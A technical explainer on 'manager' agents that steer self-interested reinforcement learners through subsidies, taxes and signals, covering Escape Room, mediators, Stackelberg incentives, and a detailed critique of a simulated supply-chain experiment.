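# Manager agents that steer self-interested learning agents by adjusting their incentives

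## Self-interested learners and the role of a manager

In multi-agent machine learning, a manager is an added agent that steers the other agents in a shared environment by changing their rewards. The other agents are self-interested, and each learns by trial and error to collect as much reward for itself as it can. The manager can add reward for some actions, subtract it for others and show the agents signals, but it cannot give them orders or rewrite the programs that choose their actions. It learns to use these incentives and signals to raise a measure of collective success, usually the sum of all the agents' rewards. Road tolls and income taxes play a similar role among people. Researchers also call the manager an incentive designer, principal, leader or planner.

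The agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each time step $t$ an agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a number, the reward $r_t$. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total

$$J = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A Markov game puts $N$ such agents into one environment. They all act at the same moment, their joint action sets the odds of each possible next state, and agent $i$ receives its own reward $r^i$ and tries to raise its own total $J^i$. The policy that earns an agent the most, given what everyone else is doing, is its best response. When every agent is already playing a best response, nobody gains by changing alone, and the group is in a Nash equilibrium.

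Researchers commonly make each agent a naive learner, which treats the other agents as part of a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this assumption is correct if the others have frozen policies but wrong if they are learning too, because the environment then changes while each agent trains.

A manager is needed in a social dilemma, where each agent does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when they all do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

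### The Escape Room game

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a slightly richer dilemma called Escape Room, in which $n$ agents start in a room with a lever and a door. An agent that leaves by the door gets a reward of +10, but the door opens only if $m$ other agents pull the lever, and each pull gives the puller −1. Walking to a closed door also gives −1, and staying put gives 0. The episode ends when an agent leaves or after five steps.

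The best possible total is $10(n-m) - m$, which is 9 for two agents and one lever-puller, and 28 for five agents and two lever-pullers. *IQ-Flow* (2023), a paper on a later incentive method, also gives 28 as the optimum for the five-agent case.

Take the two-agent version and shrink it to a single simultaneous move. Agent A's reward is then:

| A's move | B stays put | B pulls the lever | B goes to the door |
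| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull the lever | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Go to the door | −1 | +10 | −1 |

Whatever B does, A gets exactly 1 less from pulling the lever than from staying put. Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. B then pulls the lever a third of the time, so going to the door is worth about 2.7 to A on average, and A learns to go there. B learns the same. But as both learn to prefer the door, both stop pulling the lever. If $q$ is the chance that B pulls it, the door is worth $11q - 1$ to A. Once $q$ drops below 1/11, this is negative and A does best to stay put. This illustrates Garrido-Merchán's point. The rules never changed, but the value to A of going to the door fell from about 2.7 to below zero because B was learning.

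In the full game, Yang and colleagues found that independent learners either stayed at the start or went straight to the door, and their collective return was negative. Lack of exploration does not explain this, because agents in the one-move version find the +10 reward early and often, but it never goes to the agent that pulled the lever.

If someone pays 1.1 for each pull, the middle row of the table changes from −1 to +0.1. Pulling is now better than staying put or walking to a closed door, though walking through an open door is still far better. Leaving aside randomised play, the only equilibria are the two in which one agent pulls and the other leaves. The agents' rewards before payments then add up to 9, and the payment is 1.1. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that any payment above 1 is enough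 in theory. A payment below 1 doesn't change either agent's best moves.

### What a manager can and cannot do

In the 2020 paper, the agents learned to reward one another. The 2022 paper removed that ability and added a central incentive designer, which could add between 0 and 2 to any agent's reward. A central designer is practical because it does not depend on any agent's owner choosing to install a special reward-giving learner.

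Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024), in *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, who tested a manager on a simulated supply chain, write the manager's whole influence as two substitutions:

$$r^i \leftarrow r^i + \hat r^i, \qquad s^i \leftarrow s^i \oplus \hat s^i.$$

The manager adds an incentive $\hat r^i$ to agent $i$'s raw reward and appends a signal $\hat s^i$ to the agent's observation ($\oplus$ means joining two lists of numbers end to end). In Escape Room, the signal might contain the current incentive for pulling the lever. The agent still chooses its own actions and updates its own policy to increase its total reward, including incentives.

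A manager differs from the central trainer common in cooperative multi-agent learning, which uses information from all the agents to update every policy directly. A manager also differs from a participant that regulates the others through its own actions, such as a fleet of centrally controlled cars that smooths traffic by driving steadily.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, describe an even weaker party, which cannot redesign the game, forbid any strategy, force behaviour or make the players pay. It can only promise non-negative payments for particular outcomes. For this to work, it must be able to observe what the players did, and they must trust it to pay. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies the same approach to transport. By contrast, the designer in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments sets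 income tax rates in a simulated economy, so it takes money from agents as well as handing it back.

Trust works differently when the agents are naive learners, because a promised reward has no effect on them. An agent must take the rewarded action, receive the reward and update its policy before the incentive can influence it. Yang and colleagues therefore made every agent in their 2020 experiments keep trying all its actions with some minimum probability. Their agents also could not refuse a reward, an assumption they identify as one to revisit.

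Because the agents react to whatever the manager does, the manager faces a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. Write $\eta$ for the parameters of the manager's incentive rule, $\theta^i$ for those of agent $i$'s policy, and $J^M$ for the manager's objective. The manager solves

$$\max_{\eta} \; J^M(\eta, \theta_*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_*^i \in \arg\max_{\theta^i} J^i(\theta^i, \theta_*^{-i}; \eta) \ \text{ for every agent } i,$$

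with $\theta_*^{-i}$ standing for the policies of all agents other than $i$. The manager never chooses $\theta$. It can only choose $\eta$ and live with the $\theta$ that results.

### Shared rewards and mediators

A simpler fix would be to give every agent the group's average reward. In the two-agent Escape Room, each agent would then receive 4.5 whenever one pulls the lever and the other leaves, so pulling the lever would be in everyone's interest. This may be sensible if one developer owns all the agents.

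A shared global reward is probably not a solution if the agents belong to different parties. Yang and colleagues object that it scales badly to large populations and that self-interested parties may refuse it. For example, with five agents and two lever-pullers, an equal share is worth 5.6, so an agent that expects to leave by the door gives up 4.4 by joining. Equal shares also weaken the link between effort and reward. The 2022 paper compares them to a uniform redistribution of income, which lowers productivity.

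Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that blending agents' interests replaces the game with an easier one rather than making the agents more cooperative. An agent trained to care about the group can also be exploited by one that was not. They want to reserve the word "cooperation" for equilibrium behaviour among agents who keep their own goals.

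This objection may also apply to managers, since they change rewards too. Ivanov and colleagues concede that the distinction is blurry, because a rewritten reward can always be described as a payment from a third party. But they add that once it is a payment, the natural question is how small it can be while the agents still cooperate. That seems the right basis for the distinction, because a programmer rewrites a reward function for free, whereas a manager's incentives come out of somebody's budget and their size counts against the scheme.

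Their own solution is a mediator, a third party that plays for the agents that agree to it. Before play, each agent either commits to the mediator or plays for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates if both players have committed and defects for a lone committer. With the payoffs given earlier, committing never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 when the other player commits. In longer games, an agent may commit only every $k$ steps and is then bound for $k$ steps. A larger $k$ gives the mediator more power to raise welfare.

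Older mediator designs punish an agent that doesn't delegate by using all the agents that did to hurt it. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant-booking platform that sends every delegating diner to the same restaurant as the lone holdout, so that most of them go hungry. The paper's Pareto mediator asks each agent for an intended action and whether it wants to delegate. It then looks for actions for the delegating agents that maximise the sum of their payoffs without leaving any of them worse off than under the actions they submitted. Delegating never hurts an agent when there are two players, but staying out is sometimes better when there are more.

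Escape Room shows the difference between delegation and payment. If both agents stay put, each gets 0. Any change from there that opens the door leaves one of them at −1, so the Pareto mediator's constraint forbids it. A mediator of the kind Ivanov and colleagues train could in principle pick at random which agent pulls the lever, which is worth 4.5 to each on average, but the agent picked still ends up with −1, and both must have handed over control beforehand. A manager lets the agents choose their own actions and compensates the one that pulls. A weaker type of third party only recommends actions and has to allow for agents ignoring it. Agents can also ignore the manager's signals, which is one reason to back them with payments.

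### Where the idea comes from

Akatsuka and colleagues say their manager draws on the token economy and automated mechanism design. In a token economy, a technique from behavioural psychology, people earn tokens for desired behaviour and later exchange them for goods. Mechanism design means writing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good outcome. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, proposed having a computer create the rules for each setting. *A Grey-Box Approach to Automated Mechanism Design* (2010) describes this task as a search through possible mechanisms, and favours starting from an existing one and altering parts of it. Akatsuka and colleagues extend these ideas to a problem that runs over many steps, in which the agents are still learning while the manager learns.

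Auction designers worry about getting bidders to report their private valuations truthfully. Yang and colleagues argue that this concern does not generally carry over to learning agents, because an agent's preferences are its reward function, which the incentives keep changing.

The idea of a principal who pays an agent for what it produces comes from principal-agent theory, or contract theory. As Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012) summarise in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, the agent may hide its skills and costs before signing or take actions that the principal cannot see, and it can refuse a contract that leaves it too badly off.

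The closest earlier mathematical model is the game named in that paper's title. In an ordinary Stackelberg game, which dates from 1934, a leader commits to a decision and a follower responds. In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader instead announces a rule for how its decision will depend on what the follower does, and the follower then acts knowing the rule. Control theorists have long called such rules incentives. Zheng, Basar and Cruz (1984) derived them for settings including ones where the leader only partly observes the follower.

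Groot and colleagues work through a small example. The leader picks a number $u_L$ and the follower a number $u_F$, and each wants to minimise a cost:

$$J_L = (u_F - 5)^2 + u_L^2, \qquad J_F = u_L^2 + u_F^2 - u_L u_F.$$

The leader would like $u_L = 0$ and $u_F = 5$, for a cost of zero. If it commits to $u_L = 0$, the follower picks $u_F = 0$ and the leader's cost is 25. The follower's best reply to any fixed $u_L$ is half of it, so the leader's best fixed decision is $u_L = 2$, at a cost of 20. If the leader instead announces the rule $u_L = 2u_F - 10$, the follower's cost becomes $3u_F^2 - 30u_F + 100$, which is smallest at $u_F = 5$, where the rule sets $u_L$ to 0. The leader gets the outcome it wanted because of how the rule would have made it respond to the follower's other choices.

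The calculation takes one line because the leader knows the follower's cost function exactly. Bilevel problems in general are much harder. They are NP-hard even with linear costs and constraints, so no known method solves every large instance exactly in reasonable time. A manager of learning agents typically knows less than Groot's leader, since it may have to discover how the agents respond by observing them while they are changing.

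## A complete case: a manager in a simulated supply chain

Akatsuka and colleagues built a manager that had to learn how three simulated factories respond to incentives. Two of the three authors work at Hitachi, the Japanese industrial company, and the third at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They presented the study in August 2023 at DemocrAI, a workshop in Macao on democracy and AI that welcomed preliminary work, and released it as a preprint in September 2024. The paper is short and reports one experiment, which is small enough for a reader to check much of it by hand.

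*Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using DNN-Weight Evolution to Optimize Supply Chain Performance* (2018) had already listed two obstacles to using reinforcement learning in supply chains, one of which is that learning stagnates in a way similar to the prisoner's dilemma.

### One simulated week

The simulated chain has two suppliers, three factories and three retailers. Each retailer buys from only one factory, but every factory can buy parts from either supplier. The cheap supplier charges 2 per part and can make 100 parts a day, while the expensive one charges 5 and can make 450. The factories assemble parts into items and sell each item for 10.

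One step of the simulation covers seven days:

1. On day 1 the factories order parts. The suppliers make and deliver them over the following days, and delivery takes longer when orders exceed a supplier's daily capacity. Assembly takes one more day.
2. On day 2 the retailers' orders come in. Demand is random, anywhere from 50 to 150 with every value equally likely. The factories have only a forecast of it, with a random error whose standard deviation is 30.
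3. From day 3 to day 7 the factories ship items as early as they can. Only items that leave on day 3 count as on time.

A factory carries unfilled orders into later weeks. It keeps surplus items as stock, at a charge of 1 per item. An episode lasts 52 steps, or about a year.

The factories are the self-interested agents. Each week, a factory chooses how many parts to order from each of two suppliers, between 0 and 99.

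### What a factory earns

Half of a factory's reward comes from its own profit and half from the punctuality of the whole chain:

$$r^i_t = 0.5\, r^{p,i}_t + 0.5\, r^{OFR}_t.$$

With the study's prices filled in, the profit part is

$$r^{p,i}_t = \frac{10\,N^i_t - 2\,a^{i,0}_t - 5\,a^{i,1}_t - I^i_t - 400}{300},$$

where $N^i_t$ is the number of items the factory ships, $a^{i,0}_t$ and $a^{i,1}_t$ are its orders from the cheap and the dear supplier, and $I^i_t$ is its stock. The constants 400 and 300 have no economic meaning. Akatsuka and colleagues chose them to bring the reward into a range of roughly 0 to 1.

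The punctuality part depends on the order fulfilment ratio (OFR), the share of all orders in the chain that ship on time. This part is 1 if the ratio reaches the target of 0.8 and 0 otherwise. All three factories receive the same value, so a factory that ships some items late still receives its 0.5 if the other two ship enough on time for the chain to reach the target.

### The dilemma in numbers

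The following figures are calculated from these parameters, not taken from the experiment's results. Moving one part from the cheap supplier to the expensive one costs a factory 3 more, which lowers its reward by 0.5 × 3/300 = 0.005. Meeting the target adds 0.5 to each factory's reward, or 1.5 for all three. The factories therefore gain as a group from meeting the target if they have to move fewer than 300 parts in total. A single factory gains from moving fewer than 100 parts, but only if its move determines whether the chain meets the target.

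The number of parts that must move from the cheap supplier to the expensive one is easier to work out for a simplified week. In this week, every retailer orders exactly 100 items, each item needs one part, nobody has stock left over, and only parts made on the first day can ship as items on day 3. If all three factories buy everything from the cheap supplier, it receives orders for 300 parts and makes 100 of them on the first day, so a third of the items ship on time. The target is 240 items on time, so about 140 parts have to come from the expensive supplier. The table compares four ways of ordering and ignores the rule that limits an order to 99 parts.

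| Weekly orders | Shipped on time | Reward per factory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three buy 100 cheap parts | 33% | 0.67 each |
| One buys 100 dear parts, the others buy cheap | 67% | 0.17 for the one, 0.67 for the others |
| Each buys 47 dear and 53 cheap parts | 80% | 0.93 each |
| Two buy 70 dear and 30 cheap parts, the third buys cheap | 80% | 0.82 for the two, 1.17 for the third |

Akatsuka and colleagues say the problem is that some factories should order more from the expensive supplier, but none would want to because it reduces profit. This is true in the first row. A factory that switches alone can't lift the chain to 80% however much it buys, so it pays for the expensive parts and gets nothing back.

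It is wrong in the third row. A factory that goes back to cheap parts saves 0.235 (47 × 0.005), but the chain then misses the target and the factory loses 0.5. Once all the factories are buying enough expensive parts, each does best to keep buying them.

So this is a threshold game, with one stable arrangement in which no factory contributes and others in which just enough do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. The fourth row is stable too, because the two contributing factories each spend 0.35 to keep 0.5. The factory that contributes nothing earns the most in that row, so the factories have a reason to fight over which of them gets to do so.

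A manager has less to do in a threshold game than in a prisoner's dilemma. In Escape Room, someone has to reward an agent every time it pulls the lever, because pulling it never benefits that agent otherwise. Here a manager may only have to get the factories from the first row to one of the last two, after which their own rewards could keep them there.

### What the manager observes, shows and pays

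At the start of each step, the manager observes everything the three factories observe, plus the orders they placed in the previous step. Each factory's observation has 175 numbers, which cover the state of the suppliers, the factory's own state, demand forecasts and the current time step. The previous orders add 6 numbers, so the manager's observation has 3 × 175 + 6 = 531 numbers.

In the supply chain, Akatsuka and colleagues tied the manager's signals and payments together. The manager shows factory $i$ two numbers between 0 and 1, $\hat s^i_t = (\hat s^{i,0}_t, \hat s^{i,1}_t)$, one for each supplier. The factory sees them before it orders. One step later it receives

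$$\hat r^i_t = \hat s^i_{t-1} \cdot a^i_{t-1} = \hat s^{i,0}_{t-1}\, a^{i,0}_{t-1} + \hat s^{i,1}_{t-1}\, a^{i,1}_{t-1}.$$

The signal therefore gives that week's subsidy per part from the cheap supplier and per part from the expensive one. A factory that learns what the two numbers mean can tell before ordering how much subsidy each part will earn. The manager also cannot mislead a factory about its payment, because it pays the rates it shows.

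All the rates are zero or more, so the manager can subsidise but never tax. It can give each of the three factories a different rate and change the rates from week to week. This might be useful when one factory has plenty of stock and another has none.

The manager adds up the factories' raw rewards and subtracts what it pays out:

$$J^M = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i \left( r^i_t - \hat r^i_t \right).$$

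The manager's score would rise if it got the same orders for less, so it has a reason to look for the smallest payments that work. Akatsuka and colleagues say the approach suits cases where an independent organisation benefits from the agents' profits and can return some of those profits to them.

### Training and results

The factories and the manager all learn by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). In DDPG, one neural network chooses an action, a second estimates the long-run reward of that action, and training adjusts the first to choose actions with higher estimates. Each network has two hidden layers of 128 units. The manager is a naive learner, like the factories, so training is not guaranteed to converge.

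Akatsuka and colleagues ran the factories with and without a manager, for 500 episodes each time and with 10 different random seeds. They scored the last 25 episodes of training rather than separate test runs. The average scores per step were:

| Setting | Factories' reward | Raw reward | Manager's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No manager | 0.505 ± 0.025 | 0.505 ± 0.025 | 0.505 ± 0.025 |
| With a manager | 0.625 ± 0.079 | 0.617 ± 0.079 | 0.610 ± 0.079 |

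The factories' reward includes the payments, and the raw reward excludes them. The manager's score is the raw reward minus the payments. The manager's formula sums over three factories, but the score here must be an average per factory, because the sum would be near 1.8.

If the ± figures are standard deviations across the ten runs, the gain of 0.112 in raw reward is a little over four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to lucky seeds. But the spread is about three times as wide with a manager as without one, so the manager seems to have helped much more in some runs than in others.

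The factories bought mostly from the cheap supplier when there was no manager. With a manager, they bought more from the expensive supplier, and the chain met its target more often. The profit part of the reward fell, but the punctuality part rose by more.

Since profit fell, better punctuality must have added more than the total gain of 0.112. Each week on target is worth 0.5, so the share of weeks on target must have risen by more than 0.112/0.5, or 22 percentage points, which is at least 12 more weeks in a 52-week year.

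Akatsuka and colleagues report gains of 23.8% for the factories, 22.2% in raw reward and 20.1% for the manager, though the last figure should be 20.8% based on the printed scores. They also give the manager's spread as 0.051 in the text but 0.079 in the table. These slips don't affect the conclusion.

The percentages are not very informative because they depend on the arbitrary constant of 400 in the profit formula. If the constant were 300, every score would be about 0.17 higher and the same gain in raw reward would be 17%. Converting the gain into the simulation's money is more informative. One unit of profit is worth 0.5/300 of reward, so the gain of 0.112 equals about 67 units per factory per week, or the price of nearly seven items.

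### A payment worth one and a half parts

The payments were tiny. The gaps between the three scores with a manager are 0.007 and 0.008, so the manager paid each factory about 0.0075 per week on average. That is 4.5 units of money, which is less than half the price of one item and enough to cover the extra cost of buying about one and a half parts from the more expensive supplier.

In the simplified week, each factory has to move about 47 parts at a cost of 0.235, and the payment would cover roughly 3% of that. So at the end of training, the manager can't have been compensating the factories for anywhere near the full cost of buying expensive parts, and something else must have kept them buying those parts.

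The most likely candidate is the shared punctuality reward. Akatsuka and colleagues report that the manager handed out incentives at random early in training and then quickly reduced them. The early payments may have moved the factories from an arrangement where none buys expensive parts to one where enough of them do. Each factory would then have lost 0.5 a week by going back, so the manager could stop paying without much changing.

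If that is what happened, the manager found a very cheap way to solve the problem, but it depends on the threshold and would not work in a game like Escape Room. A simple test, which the study does not include, would be to switch the manager off after training and see whether the factories keep buying expensive parts.

The signal itself might also have helped, even with no money attached. The manager sees all three factories and sends a signal to each, so the signal could carry information about the other two, such as whether they are short of stock. That information would be useful to three factories that need 140 expensive parts between them.

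The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the payments, because the same two numbers serve as both signals and payments. Separating them would take one run in which the factories see the signals but receive no payments, and another in which they receive the payments but can't see the signals. But the small payments suggest that the signals carried little information by the end, since a large signal means a large payment unless the factory orders almost nothing from that supplier.

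The early payments may instead have helped only by disrupting the behavior of agents that had learned badly. A random subsidy on both suppliers rewards a factory for ordering more of everything, and larger orders build up stock, which lets the factory ship on time. Any disturbance that made the factories try larger orders might have had a similar effect, even without a manager that learns.

### How large can a payment be?

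Anyone rebuilding the experiment would first have to determine the scale of the payments. Akatsuka and colleagues define an order as a whole number of parts. If the payment formula uses these whole numbers, the largest possible payment is 99 + 99 = 198 per week, against a normal reward of about 1. But a factory's network first produces numbers between 0 and 1, which the program multiplies by 100 and rounds down. If the formula uses the numbers from before this conversion, the largest payment is about 2.

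The scale used for orders changes what the manager has to learn. If orders are counted in parts, a signal of 0.005 for the more expensive supplier and 0 for the cheaper one cancels the price difference. The manager would have to find its useful signals in the bottom hundredth of its range, because larger signals would create subsidies that outweigh every other part of a factory's reward. If orders are between 0 and 1, the signal that cancels the price difference is 0.5, the middle of the range.

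The second version seems more likely, but this is a guess. If an untrained manager sends signals of around 0.5 and the factories order around 50 parts from each supplier, it would pay about 50 per week in the first version and about 0.5 in the second. Akatsuka and colleagues say only that the early payments raised the factories' scores at first, and they would surely have said more if those payments had been fifty times the normal reward. They offer their data on request, but the paper doesn't link to any code.

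### Missing comparisons

The study's only comparison is between having the manager and having none. This shows that adding a manager helped these factories, but not that the manager had to be able to learn.

The obvious comparison is with a fixed subsidy. Paying every factory 3 units for each expensive part would cancel the price difference from the first day, without any training. This would cost more than the learned manager's final payments, but the subsidy could be smaller or end after a while. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from adjusting the incentives automatically, which is the feature the paper is named after.

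A second missing run is one where a single learner controls all three factories and maximises their total reward. Its score would give a rough upper limit on how well the factories could do. In the simplified week, each factory earns a reward of 0.93 when it buys 47 expensive parts, compared with 0.617 in the study. The 0.93 is too optimistic, because random demand forces the factories in the study to hold spare stock and fall behind on some orders. Still, the gap of 0.31 is large compared with the gain of 0.112.

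The best possible result may not require many expensive parts. Keeping one item in stock for a week costs 1 unit, or 0.0017 of reward, a third of the cost of moving one part to the expensive supplier. A factory could hold a modest reserve of items made from cheap parts, ship from it on day 3 and refill it later in the week. With demand fixed at 100, we calculate that a reserve of 47 items per factory would meet the target at a reward of about 1.09 each. The shift towards the expensive supplier shows that the manager changed the factories' behaviour, but not that it led them to the best plan.

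By the same arithmetic, the factories without a manager could earn 0.67 each without ever meeting the target, by buying only cheap parts and selling 100 items a week. They actually earned 0.505, which raises the question of why they fell short. The shortfall of about 0.16 equals the cost of holding almost 100 unsold items every week.

Uncertain demand must explain part of it. But the agents may also have learned to order poorly, or the simulator may include costs that the description leaves out. If the agents learned poorly, some of the manager's advantage could come from fixing ordinary mistakes rather than from resolving a conflict of interest. A run in which one learner controls all the factories would help here too, because it would have no conflict of interest.

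### Higher profits?

Akatsuka and colleagues conclude that the manager "increases the total profit of all the players". Their results contradict this if profit means money, because the profit part of the reward went down. The total reward went up, but it includes meeting the target, which counts for as much as 300 units of profit per factory. The payments came to 4.5 units a week, so they could have made up for the lost profit only if the loss was very small.

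In a later article for Hitachi, Akatsuka goes further and credits the manager with "higher profits for all the factories". The published scores are averages over the three factories, so they can't show that each one gained. The fourth row of the table of orders shows that two factories can bear the whole cost of delivering on time while the third does best of all. By sending different signals to different factories, the manager might even have encouraged such a split. Separate scores would settle whether every factory gained, and a company deciding whether to join such a scheme would want to see them.

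The main result still holds. Deliveries became more punctual, and the factories were better off on average if punctuality is worth what the reward function assumes. But the size of the benefit depends on a weight that the experimenters chose. If customers cared less about late deliveries, the same change in orders could be a loss.

### Agents that are not naive

Akatsuka and colleagues discuss only one limitation of their work, which is that their factories are naive learners. Real agents might be clever enough to exploit the manager, or might stick to their old policies whatever it offers. The researchers call for work on how the design of the agents affects the result.

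Their later accounts of the project add no such experiment. The article by Akatsuka retells the supply-chain study, and a Japanese-language notice, Hitachi's *グローバルな価値創生を推進する日立の研究開発のご紹介* (2025), lists it as one of three projects for a talk in May 2025. The other two, also joint work with Mila, deal with agents that are harder to exploit. Best Response Shaping trains an agent against an imaginary opponent that searches for weaknesses in its policy. LOQA gives an agent a model of how its opponents learn, so it can choose actions that encourage them to cooperate.

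The researchers tested both methods on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and on the Coin Game, a more complex version of it. Agents using either method would be a harder test for the manager than the factories were, but neither account mentions combining them with the manager.

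## What the manager pays for and what it maximises

The supply-chain manager paid each factory for the parts it ordered, and subtracted those payments from its own score. A manager could instead pay for on-time deliveries, or leave payments out of its score on the grounds that the money only moves from one party to another. What the manager pays for shapes what the agents learn to do, while how it scores payments determines which behaviour it tries to bring about.

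### What a payment can depend on

Payment rules differ mainly in what triggers the payment, which determines what the manager must be able to observe. In this table, $s$ is the state, $a^i$ is agent $i$'s action, $o$ is an outcome, $z^i$ is agent $i$'s income and $T$ is a tax schedule.

| Payment depends on | Incentive for agent $i$ | What the manager must observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own action | $p(a^i)$ | Each agent's action |
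| The state and the action | $p(s, a^i)$ | The state and each agent's action |
| An outcome, such as a completed goal | $b(o)$ | The outcome only |
| Everyone's actions | $p^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^n)$ | The state and the joint action |
| Income | $-T(z^i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j T(z^j)$ | Each agent's income |

The supply-chain rule belongs in the second row because the manager reset its subsidy rates each week after observing the factories. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) uses the same kind of rule for a manager with a single agent. The manager observes the state and posts a payment of zero or more for every available action before the agent chooses. A payment that depends on the state can stop once the action it rewards is no longer useful.

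Sometimes the manager can see only the results of actions, not the actions themselves. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the manager, called the principal, pays the agent an amount $b(o)$ that depends on the outcome $o$ of a hidden action. The agent receives $r(s,a) + b(o)$ and the principal receives $r^p(s,o) - b(o)$. The payments can't be negative, a restriction economists call limited liability.

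We can use one of their examples to calculate how much more a principal pays when it can't see the agent's effort. Effort costs the agent 0.8 and produces a good outcome 90% of the time. Without effort, a good outcome occurs 10% of the time. In a single round, a principal that could see the effort would pay 0.8 for it. A principal that sees only the outcome has to pay 1 for each good one, because effort raises the agent's chance of being paid by only 80 percentage points. The average payment is then 0.9, which is 0.1 more than the effort costs the agent. The principal could reduce the average to 0.8 by paying 0.9 for a good outcome and fining the agent 0.1 for a bad one, but limited liability rules out the fine.

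The simplest contract of this kind pays for a completed goal and pays nothing for any other outcome. This is harder to use with several agents. Suppose every agent in the five-agent Escape Room receives a bonus when the door opens. The agents that stay put collect the same bonus as the two that pull the lever. An agent still has a reason to pull if the door won't open without its help, but otherwise it does better to leave the pulling to others.

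Yang and colleagues' 2022 paper uses the most general rule. The manager's payments depend on the state and on what every agent did, so it could, for example, stop paying agents to pull the lever when more of them pull it than the door needs. The manager's network sets one payment for each type of action, whoever takes it, which keeps the network small when there are many agents.

Attaching detailed conditions to payments can produce more welfare from the same total subsidy. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins of two colours and each agent's own colour is worth five times as much to it as the other. For the same total subsidy, a simpler hand-written payment scheme produced much lower welfare than the learned one.

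### Taxing income

Yang and colleagues' simulated economy uses the last row of the table. Its agents gather resources, trade them and build houses for coins. The manager splits income into seven brackets with thresholds $m_0 = 0 < m_1 < \dots$ and chooses a rate $\tau_b$ between 0 and 1 for each. An agent with income $z$ pays

$$T(z) = \sum_b \tau_b \max\bigl(0,\ \min(z, m_{b+1}) - m_b\bigr),$$

so each rate applies only to the part of the income that falls within its bracket. At the end of each tax period the manager divides the revenue equally among the agents.

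The lowest thresholds are 10, 39 and 84 coins. Suppose the first three rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, and there are two agents with incomes of 50 and 10. The first agent pays 1 + 5.8 + 3.3 = 10.1 in tax and the second pays 1. Each gets back half of the 11.1 collected, so they end up with 45.45 and 14.55. If the first agent earns one more coin, it keeps 0.70 of it directly and gets 0.15 back as its share of the tax.

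This manager observes the whole map and each agent's income and inventory, but not the agents' skills or how much they dislike work, so it uses income as a proxy for these. It can't distinguish an agent that earns a lot because it is skilled at building from one that earns the same by working longer, and it taxes them equally.

### Paying for a stand-in

Rewarding agents for a proxy, or stand-in, for the manager's goal gives them a reason to produce the proxy even when it no longer serves that goal. This could happen in Cleanup, a standard test game for social dilemmas. Agents earn +1 for each apple they collect, and apples appear more slowly as waste builds up in a river. An agent can clear waste by going to the river and firing a cleaning beam, but the others can take the apples meanwhile.

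Yang and colleagues' manager pays agents for firing the beam, not for removing waste. If the payment were fixed, an agent could earn it by firing at clean water. The manager can avoid this because it also observes the whole map and can set the payment to zero when there is nothing to clean. A manager that received only a count of beams fired could not do this.

Paying for the waste removed would avoid the problem but bring back the difficulties of paying for outcomes. The manager would have to work out which agent removed the waste, and agents would bear the risk of results they don't fully control.

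### Charging agents for their effect on others

Under the Pigouvian principle, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, the manager charges each agent an amount equal to the harm its action does to others, or pays it an amount equal to the benefit. Economists call this effect on others an externality, and a carbon tax is the usual example of charging for one. An agent charged or paid this way gains from changing its behaviour only if the group gains, because its own gain minus the harm to others is the group's total gain.

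In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, a player that defects against a cooperator raises its own reward from 2 to 3 and cuts the other's from 2 to 0. The charge is therefore 2, which leaves the defector with 1. Against another defector the harm is also 2, since the other player's reward falls from 3 to 1. With the charge, cooperating is better in both cases. Paying each player 2 to cooperate would change their choices in the same way, but it would cost the manager 4 in every round of mutual cooperation, whereas the charge costs it nothing.

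A Pigouvian payment, which equals an agent's effect on the rewards of others, can be far more than a manager needs to pay. In the two-agent Escape Room, if one agent pulls the lever while the other walks to the door, the other's reward rises from −1 to +10. The Pigouvian payment would be 11, although 1.1 is enough to make pulling better than staying put.

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, train a manager to find such charges in Markov games. They define the externality of agent $i$'s action as

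$$E^i = Q^*(s, \mathbf{a}^*) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}^*_{-i}, a^i),$$

where $Q$ is the expected discounted total of all the agents' rewards, $\mathbf{a}^*$ is the best joint action and $\mathbf{a}^*_{-i}$ is the same joint action without agent $i$'s part. This is the welfare that the group loses when only agent $i$ departs from the best plan.

This charge differs slightly from Pigou's because the total includes agent $i$'s own reward. A lone defection in the prisoner's dilemma above lowers the total from 4 to 3, so the charge would be 1. The defector would then get 2, the same as it gets by cooperating, and would have no reason to prefer either. The printed formula also adds the loss to the agent's reward, so agents would gain by doing damage. Hua and colleagues say that their tax makes cooperation the dominant choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so they presumably mean to subtract the loss.

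The trained manager doesn't calculate $E^i$ directly, since that would require knowing the best joint action. It observes the state and everyone's actions, then sets a tax rate $\theta_i$ and an allowance rate $\delta_i$ for each agent:

$$F^i = -\theta_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r_j.$$

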